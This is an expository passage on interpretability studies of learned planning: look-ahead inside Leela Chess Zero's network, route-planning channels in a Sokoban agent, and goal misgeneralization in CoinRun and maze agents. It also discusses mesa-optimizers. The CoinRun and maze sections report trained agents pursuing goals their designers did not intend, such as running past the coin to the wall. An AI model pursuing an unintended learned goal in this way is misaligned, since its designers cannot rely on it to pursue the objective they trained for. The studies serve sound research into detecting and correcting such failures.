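AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, also combines a learned network with a search procedure that people wrote. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, including what counts as a win, a draw or a loss, but no openings, piece values or advice on strategy.

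Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an openly available chess engine with the same design. Researchers have studied its network closely, partly because it plays well even without the search.

### How the engine chooses a move

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search uses both. It repeatedly follows a sequence of possible moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network then estimates the value of that position, and the search averages the estimate into the score of every move in the sequence. If the sequence ends the game, the search uses the actual result instead.

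To decide which move to explore next, the search picks the one with the highest total. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the formula for Leela:

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here Q is the average value found after the move, P is the move's probability from the policy output, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move has had 90 of them, with an average value of 0.10 and a probability of 0.60, so its total is about 0.20. A sacrifice has had the other 10, with an average value of 0.30 and a probability of 0.05, so its total is about 0.37. The search explores the sacrifice next, despite its low probability. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

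AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. Training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term compares v, the network's value for a position, with z, the result of the game. The second compares p(a), the probability that the network gave to move a, with π(a), the share of the search's visits that went to that move. The network therefore learns to predict in one step what the search would choose after 800 simulated sequences. Better predictions then improve the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

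*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) went further with MuZero, which searches using a learned world model instead of the rules. After each imagined action, the model predicts the reward, the value and the likely next moves. It is trained only to make these predictions accurately, so its internal states don't have to resemble a board.

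### The network without the search

With search switched off, Leela can play the move its network gives the highest probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) notes that a program playing this way reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. MuZero also played Atari games well with almost no search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that its policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

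That phrase could mean that the network has stored a huge number of habits, such as moving a knight to any square from which it attacks two valuable pieces, and chooses good moves without representing anything that happens afterwards. It could also mean that the network works out some of the later moves within its own layers, in which case training has produced a little of what Ginsberg thought a chess player needed.

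Leela's network is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model. It has 15 layers and represents each of the board's 64 squares separately, so researchers can examine or change the activations for a single square. Attention heads carry information between squares.

### Finding the next move but one

Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles to look for signs of future moves inside the network. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land.

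"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. It discarded those that a much weaker network could solve, since they might not require look-ahead, and kept only those that Leela solved. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

The researchers first used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position in which the winning move no longer worked, for example by removing a pawn. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.

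Replacing the activations for the follow-up square in layer 10 had an unusually large effect, enough on average to reduce a 50 percent probability for the correct move to about 13 percent. The researchers also tested the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square where the first move landed and the one they had altered. Replacing that square's activations would reduce the same probability only to about 37 percent.

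Next, the researchers studied how the information travelled. An attention head has a table of 4,096 numbers, one for each ordered pair of squares, which control how much information passes between the two squares. In one head in layer 12, they zeroed the number that let information pass from the follow-up square to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

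Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose connections resembled the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Blocking the matching heads in this way had a large effect in 60 percent of the puzzles tested, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

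Finally, they trained a probe to predict the square where the follow-up move would land, using the network's activations and the square where the first move landed. It was right 92 percent of the time. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right only 15 percent of the time, so the accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead. The probe shows that the network contains information about a future move, and the interventions show that the current move depends on it. But the researchers chose hard puzzles with one clear solution, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

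Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines. Working out the consequences of a move counts as search only if the network also makes that comparison.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both questions in the same network. He reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, counting both players' moves from the one the network is about to make, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. A probe for it did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching its square had a small effect.

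To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz needed positions in which it was divided between two first moves, each with its own predictable continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met his conditions. He then patched the destination square of one line's follow-up move. This often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

The move probabilities add up to one, so weakening one line tends to raise the probability of the other. Still, the intervention changed information about a later move in the rejected line, which suggests that the network was using that information to rate the line. If so, the network scores at least two candidate moves by what would follow them, which is close to search.

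The network's look-ahead may be a very restricted kind of search. The search programmed into AlphaZero can keep generating new lines for as long as it has time, whereas the network has a fixed number of layers. The components involved also vary with the type of position. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters more when checkmate is near, while another head in the same layer matters more when it isn't. But the layer-12 head responds to similar patterns of moves whether they occur now or a few moves later, so it isn't limited to one fixed moment. Cruz concedes that he can't determine whether the network is really planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

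### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions where look-ahead inside the network identifies the winning move but the network doesn't play it.

The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. It skips the contribution of the later layers and passes the activations to the policy output. These moves generally improved with depth. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,670 just before the last one and 2,268 at the normal output.

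But in some puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer and then fell behind another move. Starting with the same Lichess collection and similar filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave the player's later moves more than 50 percent probability once the earlier ones had been made, so it could evidently continue a winning line that had already been started.

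About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

To test whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the earlier layers found the right move by luck, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the same connection in layer 12 again made the correct move much less likely in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles.

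They also checked whether the earlier solution depended on look-ahead, using puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. After they removed the one connection, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. Removing a similar connection in another head too raised this to 44.4 percent. These figures are minimums because information can take other routes, so it remains unclear how many of the solutions came from look-ahead.

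The value output gives another sign that the network can recognize the right move. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This doesn't show that the network had identified the correct move when it chose another, because obtaining those ratings requires making each move on the board and running the network again. The value output mostly detects the win only after the correct move has been made, as its average win probability is 21.6 percent for the original puzzle and 75.6 percent after that move.

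### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned bias towards safe moves was displacing the sacrifices. To measure this bias, they used handwritten formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how the moves each layer favoured would change these scores. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

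They then tried to push the network in the opposite direction by adding a change to the activations in one of the last layers, which they had worked out would make its chosen moves put less weight on the opponent's threats. They chose the strength of the change using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, on which the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The change recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

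This is good evidence that the bias contributes to the failures. Random changes to the activations helped much less, and the effect was larger than expected from simply making captures and checks more likely. But with the intervention, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than restore lost solutions. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so making the network bolder should help with many of them, whatever caused the original mistake. Sandmann and colleagues also say they don't know exactly how the network implements the bias.

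To check whether training could have taught the network to prefer the wrong moves in these positions, the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training examples on every forgotten puzzle. The correct move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of them. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned from examples that favoured the solution. They probably never came up, and the network applied a preference that usually works in the games it learned from.

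The written search also corrects most of these mistakes when the engine plays normally. The table shows how often the engine played the right first move in the forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it could examine. The last column shows the results when the researchers took the move probabilities from just before the last layer.

| Positions examined | Normal network | Probabilities from before the last layer |
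|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

### Why look-ahead doesn't always decide

In STRIPS, the output of the search was the plan. Leela's hand-coded search similarly determines the move, because the engine is programmed to play the move that the search visits most. Nobody programmed the look-ahead inside the network to determine the move. It is one of many processes that affect a move's score, and the final choice depends on their combined effect.

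Suppose look-ahead adds 2 points to the score of a winning sacrifice, while a general bias against giving up pieces adds 3 points to a quiet move. If the moves are otherwise equal, the network will play the quiet move. The look-ahead has worked correctly and affected the probabilities, but it hasn't determined which move is played.

Training could easily produce this arrangement. Most sacrifices are bad, so a bias against them improves the network's predictions across millions of ordinary positions, even though it makes the network fail some puzzles. In the puzzles the network solved, the correct move ranked first just before the last layer only 76.7 percent of the time. Removing that layer would recover some sacrifices but lose many other good moves.

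Investigators who find a search-like process in a network therefore still need to know how much influence it has and what competes with it before they can predict what the network will do. This matters for the argument about mesa-optimizers, because an objective used by an internal search might not govern the system's behaviour.

### Is winning an explicit goal?

The complete engine passes the decoding test because its code contains a rule, which anyone can read, that checkmating the opponent is a win. It also passes the causal test because the search uses that rule to score finished games. If a programmer reversed the scores, the search would avoid a checkmate that it now plays.

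The replacement test gives a less clear result for Leela. Suppose the programmer wants Leela to lose and reverses only the scores for finished games. Early in a game, few of the move sequences it examines reach the end, so the search would still depend on value estimates the network learned for ordinary chess. Leela would probably play to win until it was about to give checkmate, and then avoid it. The programmer would also have to reverse the value estimates, and even then the policy output would keep directing the search towards moves that are good in ordinary chess.

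Reversing the estimates works only because losing is the opposite of winning. If the new goal were to get a knight into a corner, neither output would be much help, and someone would have to retrain the network. As in the route-finding program with the precomputed table, the goal is partly explicit, in the rule for scoring finished games, and partly compiled into the network.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. This isn't a clean replacement test, because Go has a different board and moves as well as a different way to win. MuZero's goal is even less accessible, because its search doesn't check whether a player has won and uses the network's predictions even for finished games. MuZero uses the result of a game only as a reward during training.

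On its own, Leela's network doesn't use its value output to choose a move. This output seems the obvious place to look for the goal because it contains a readable estimate of the chance of winning. But the policy and value outputs are separate branches fed by the same layers, so disconnecting the value branch would not change the chosen move.

The shared layers may still contain a description of winning. Cruz found that some heads respond more strongly when checkmate is near, which shows that the network processes checkmate differently from other outcomes. But a checkmate detector, like the charging robot's signal for being near its dock, could favour certain moves without being a stored goal.

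The steering experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Sandmann and colleagues calculated their intervention from its expected effect on the network's choices, so a change in those choices was to be expected. They showed that the intervention can make the network play less cautiously, but not that the network uses an internal description of safety when choosing a move. None of the three studies of Leela's network replaced winning with another outcome and checked whether the look-ahead then served that outcome.

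Representing future moves is different from representing an outcome to bring about, and the evidence from Leela's network is mainly about moves. A chess commentator, for example, may correctly predict the next three moves without caring who wins. The network was trained to predict the choices of a search, and working out the likely continuation is a good way to do that. Something in the network must favour lines that end well for the player to move, but that standard was the same in every game, so it could be built into the weights without being represented as an explicit goal.

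A better test would need a network trained on two versions of chess, one in which checkmate wins and one in which it loses, with a signal for which version it is playing. Investigators could then look for an internal representation of the winning condition and swap it mid-game. If the same look-ahead components began to favour the opposite lines, that would be evidence of an explicit goal. Leela can't be tested this way because it was trained only on the version in which checkmate wins.

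## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without being given a planner

Leela's network learned to predict the choices of a search that people had written, so its look-ahead might imitate that search. Researchers have found fuller plans in a much smaller network that had no search to imitate. This network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets.

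The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. With no limit on board size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems Bylander analyzed. The levels in these experiments are small, with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid inside the outer walls.

### Better results with more time

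*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries information from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

The agent is model-free and learned from reward alone. The version trained in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 point for getting a box onto a target, and gains another 10 for finishing the level. After a billion steps of training, Guez and colleagues' agent solved 99 percent of levels it had not seen before. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84 percent.

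Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time, and the DRC agent did all three. The benefit of extra time is the strongest evidence of planning, because a fixed set of habits would gain nothing from a delay. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) held their agent still for the first six steps of each level while the network kept running, which raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percent. In levels that the agent solved only with the delay, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

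The agent had also learned to delay on its own. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Most of these loops begin within the first five steps of a level. When the researchers held the agent still for six steps, about 75 percent of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced individual loops with equally long waits, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, and these agents replaced much of the looping with standing still. So most of the loops seem to be useful because they give the agent more time, though a few may be accidents.

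### Reading the plan

These results suggest that the network computes something useful during the extra time, but not what. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent of their own, which solved 97.3 percent of new levels. They guessed that a planning network would keep track of two things for each square:

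- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction

Each of these properties of a square has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers trained probes to predict these values from only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and false predictions. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. Control probes that were given only the contents of that square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the contents of the eight neighbouring squares raised the control scores only to about 0.4.

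When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps and mistakes. The routes change as the network runs. In some levels, the routes for two boxes at first lead to the same target, and a few ticks later one leads to a different target.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions, in order. Probes for the entries in such a list did only somewhat better than controls, even though they could use everything a layer stored. The plan seems to be a map of directions instead, and the network makes a new one for each level.

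To test whether extra time improves the agent's plans, the researchers held it still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 levels, the plans read by the probes became more accurate predictions of the agent's later actions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found something similar when the agent moved in loops on its own. Its plans were worse than usual at the start of a loop, and they improved about 60 percent faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

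Another experiment used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the second box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was two squares long, but three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the network extends its plan back along the corridor a few squares at a time.

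### Making the agent take the long way round

To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent had to walk to the part of the board containing the boxes in 200 levels and push a box to a target in another 200, counting rotated and mirrored copies. Normally the agent takes the short route.

A trained probe contains a pattern of numbers for each of its five values. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the network's stored numbers at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with patterns from untrained, random probes.

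| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strong for the agent's own route and good for the box's route in the third layer. It is weaker in the first layer, where the random patterns did fairly well and their results varied a lot between probes. The agent also followed a different complete route and finished the level.

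Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried a similar intervention on difficult standard levels, one square at a time. On average it redirected a box as intended in 49.3 percent of cases, and it often failed when the new direction would have jammed the box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without jamming the box, the success rate rose to 82.5 percent. If they forced a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually produced a better one and the agent followed it.

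### How the network draws a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the 2024 network makes its plans. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers inspected every channel and identified 59 as path channels, which store planned movements. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right.

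Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions at different times. Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark targets, eight pick out the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. It applies the same kernels at every square on the board. A simplified version of an example from the 2025 paper shows how kernels produce a route. Suppose a box is on B2 and a target is on D4, with columns lettered and rows numbered from the top left, and no walls are in the way. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down.

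First, kernels that respond to colours in the picture of the board put values next to the important objects. The box's square, B2, gets values for "down" and "right". C4, to the left of the target, gets a value for "right", because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target. D3, above the target, gets a value for "down".

Other kernels then extend these initial segments. A forward kernel spreads "down" from B2 to B3, where the box would be after one push. A backward kernel spreads "right" from C4 to B4, because a box on B4 would need one push to reach C4. The two segments meet at B4, where the route turns. Separate kernels handle turns by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight-line kernels, so the network tends to continue a route straight while it can. The second route grows in the same way.

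| Stage | Route that goes down first | Route that goes right first |
|---|---|---|
| First values | down on B2; right on C4 | right on B2; down on D3 |
| After extension | down on B2 and B3; right on B4 and C4 | right on B2 and C2; down on D2 and D3 |
| After competition | stays | fades |

B2 now has values of similar size for "down" and "right", but the agent can push the box only one way. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a small advantage grows quickly. In the paper's example, the weights slightly favour "down", which wins at the box's square by the end of the second step, and the extension kernels carry the result along the rest of the route. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

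To push the box down, the agent must stand on B1. The channels for the agent's own movement copy the box's route, shifted by one square, and extend it to the agent's position. Another group of channels reads the direction at the agent's current square, which determines its next move. After the move, the new picture of the board removes the completed step from the plan.

### Dead ends and bigger boards

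The kernels also allow the network to abandon a route. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target went straight past a possible turning, met a wall, turned and met another wall. Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that had extended the route spread these values back along it, weakening it until a route through the earlier turning could replace it. The new route then joined the one coming from the box.

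Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by making the negative values at the second wall positive. The network's route then went straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention at similar moments in 512 levels. It stopped the route from weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9 percent in the short-term channels, where negative values have other uses.

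To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from earlier, so the network had to recompute them from the current picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, and the share still fell by 41.3 percent.

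Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair a failure. The network's last stage accepts only boards of the size used in training, so for larger boards they replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move. The agent still failed on a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level, because the values in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares and the two ends of the route never met. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 kept the values from fading, and the agent solved the level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its appendix, the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.) Because the repair worked for the predicted reason, it is good evidence that the explanation is right, at least for these channels.

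### Comparison with STRIPS

| Part | STRIPS | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Formulas that people wrote | A picture of the board, and channels that mark objects on it |
| Operators | Preconditions, add lists and delete lists | Kernels that extend a route to the next square, and negative values at obstacles |
| Goal | A formula that a user can replace | Target squares in the picture, and weights that lead boxes to them |
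| Search | A tree of alternatives, developed one at a time | Routes that grow from boxes and targets together and suppress each other |
| Plan | An ordered list of actions | A map of directions |

The symbolic planner's operators have the closest match in the network. Just as the add list of pushthru put the box in the next room, a forward kernel extends the box's route to the next square. Negative values at walls act partly as preconditions. A network trained without a world model has therefore learned part of one.

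But it isn't a complete set of operators, because the path channels represent only where the boxes and the agent will go. STRIPS could apply an action to any list of facts and get a full description of the resulting situation. The researchers also can't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Sometimes a small change to the shape of an obstacle changes the plan for no apparent reason.

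It is harder to say whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it did not, because they had failed to find a stored value for each plan and the benefit of extra time didn't track how much work A* search needed on the same level. The 2025 paper describes routes that compete on the strength of their values, which is fairly close to scoring alternatives and choosing the best. It also calls the agent a mesa-optimizer.

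But strength is an odd way to score routes. The agent loses points for each step, so a good score would favour short routes. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) gave the network two nearly finished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network selected the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares instead of two, the network selected the short one. It seems to select whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect first, so the agent usually takes them without comparing lengths, which makes its preference for short routes a compiled goal.

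### Changing the route and changing the target

Nearly all of these interventions changed how the agent reached its goal but not the goal itself. In the levels with two routes, the box still ended up on a target. Another experiment, in the appendix to Bush and colleagues, again used corridors with a box and a target at the entrance. The agent normally pushes that box onto the nearby target and blocks its own way, so it solved none of the 200 levels without extra time. Adding the pattern for pushing the box aside, or for stepping into the corridor, often enabled it to solve them. This moved a box away from the nearest target, but the agent was still trying to get every box onto a target.

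Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) came closest to changing the agent's target. They trained a probe to identify the agent's next target and used it to intervene, but the agent's action changed to match in only 4.6 percent of cases on average, or 13.2 percent under a more generous count. The network may not store its next target as a separate item that the rest of the plan depends on, or the probe may have found the wrong numbers in the network. Interventions on the agent's own movements succeeded 20.7 percent of the time with a probe, and 53.2 percent when the researchers later changed the path channels directly. Even a perfect result for targets would only have changed which of the four marked squares came next.

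The target is much easier to change in the picture of the board. Every level has its targets in different places, and the network plans routes to them wherever they are. Bush and colleagues found that it also did this in levels with five or six boxes and targets, and even in levels from which they had removed the agent. The network therefore passes the replacement test for target positions. Like the tasks in the coding model's prompt, these positions are explicit goals that come from outside.

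The rule that boxes belong on targets, however, was the same in every training level, and it appears to be built into the weights that start routes at target-coloured squares. Somebody could send a box to any reachable square by colouring that square as a target, much as an engineer could redirect the charging robot to the workbench. But there is no obvious entry to change to keep boxes off the targets, or to have the agent walk to a corner and stay there. The researchers' maps of the network contain places for routes and target squares, but none for a description of what should happen to boxes.

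This fits the expectation that a network will develop replaceable goals for whatever varied during training and compile whatever stayed the same, but it is only one case. As with chess, a fairer test of whether networks compile what stayed the same would need an agent trained on more than one task.

### A network shaped like its board

Guez and colleagues did not build in a planning procedure, but their design suits Sokoban unusually well. The network stores separate numbers for each square, and its kernels pass information between neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. Training had to find the right weights, but the design already supplied a grid on which the network could extend a route. A similar recurrent network that they trained without the grid layout solved 74 percent of levels, compared with 99 percent for the DRC.

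Within this design, the result seems reliable. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found path channels and similar kernels in four more networks they had trained separately. Bush and colleagues found signs of the same kind of planning in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks. They also found them in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves, whose plans improved from one layer to the next. But that network, like the DRC agents, processes the board as a grid.

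All of these agents play only Sokoban, where the boxes and targets are visible from the start and give obvious places to plan forward and backward from. Bush and colleagues have preliminary results from probes in a simple version of Pac-Man, another game on a grid, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment less suited to planning.

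## CoinRun and the cheese maze: which goal did the agent learn?

In every Sokoban level, the agent scored by getting boxes onto targets, so its behaviour couldn't show whether it had learned that goal or another that would have led to the same moves. To tell such goals apart, researchers train an agent on levels where two goals call for the same actions, then test it on levels where the goals conflict.

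In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent started at the left of each level, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

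The CoinRun agent's behavior is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned points only for reaching the coin. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so running there earned just as many points.

### How often the agent missed the coin

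An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental collection by treating the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have had some influence.

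When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Two percent isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a mouse in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. In the dish game, ordinary training produced the intended behaviour when about 1 percent of the training levels separated the two goals. The other two games needed about 10 percent.

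They also proved why rare levels may have no effect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training levels separates the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best score, the agent can end up with the wrong goal whenever

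α ≤ ε

With α at 0.01, even complete failure in those levels lowers the average score by only 0.01. The researchers therefore tried methods that concentrate training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, these methods worked even when only 1 percent of the levels were of that kind. The mouse was evidently able to learn the intended goal, but ordinary training rewarded it too little for doing so.

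### Through the wall

The CoinRun agent had two outputs, much like Leela's network. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated future reward, which helped the training algorithm improve the actor. The critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level and typically peaked just in front of the end wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to the estimate.

To find out whether the actor was also heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. If the actor and the critic had shared a stored goal of reaching the wall, the agent should have stopped there or come back. The actor seems to have learned to move right, and the critic to rate being at the wall highly.

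Their version of the keys game produced odder behaviour. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This is hard to explain as part of a plan to open chests, or even to own more keys.

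### A mouse that sometimes goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents with the cheese in or near the top right corner. An agent trained with the cheese always in the corner later went there and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network from the same project that was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five squares.

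This network's behaviour was mixed. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separated at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Knowing three distances was enough to predict whether it would do so with 82.4 percent accuracy:

- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line
- from the fork to the cheese, in steps
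- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

An agent planning the shortest route to the cheese would have no use for the straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. But the agent seemed to be attracted to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walk was long. The effect was small, since leaving that distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the fork changed. The move changed in 40 percent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the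 position of the cheese.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

The researchers then chose a square and raised just one of that layer's 32,768 activations, at the matching point in one channel. The agent often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this more widely, the researchers removed the cheese and tried every square as a destination. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest route, which is roughly the probability of a correct move at each step. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 after they edited one channel and 0.695 after they edited all 11. These averages are per step, so they don't show how often the agent would reach the destination. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1 percent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

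Redirection was less reliable in larger mazes and further from the agent's usual route, which runs from its start in the bottom left to the top right. When the researchers copied in channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

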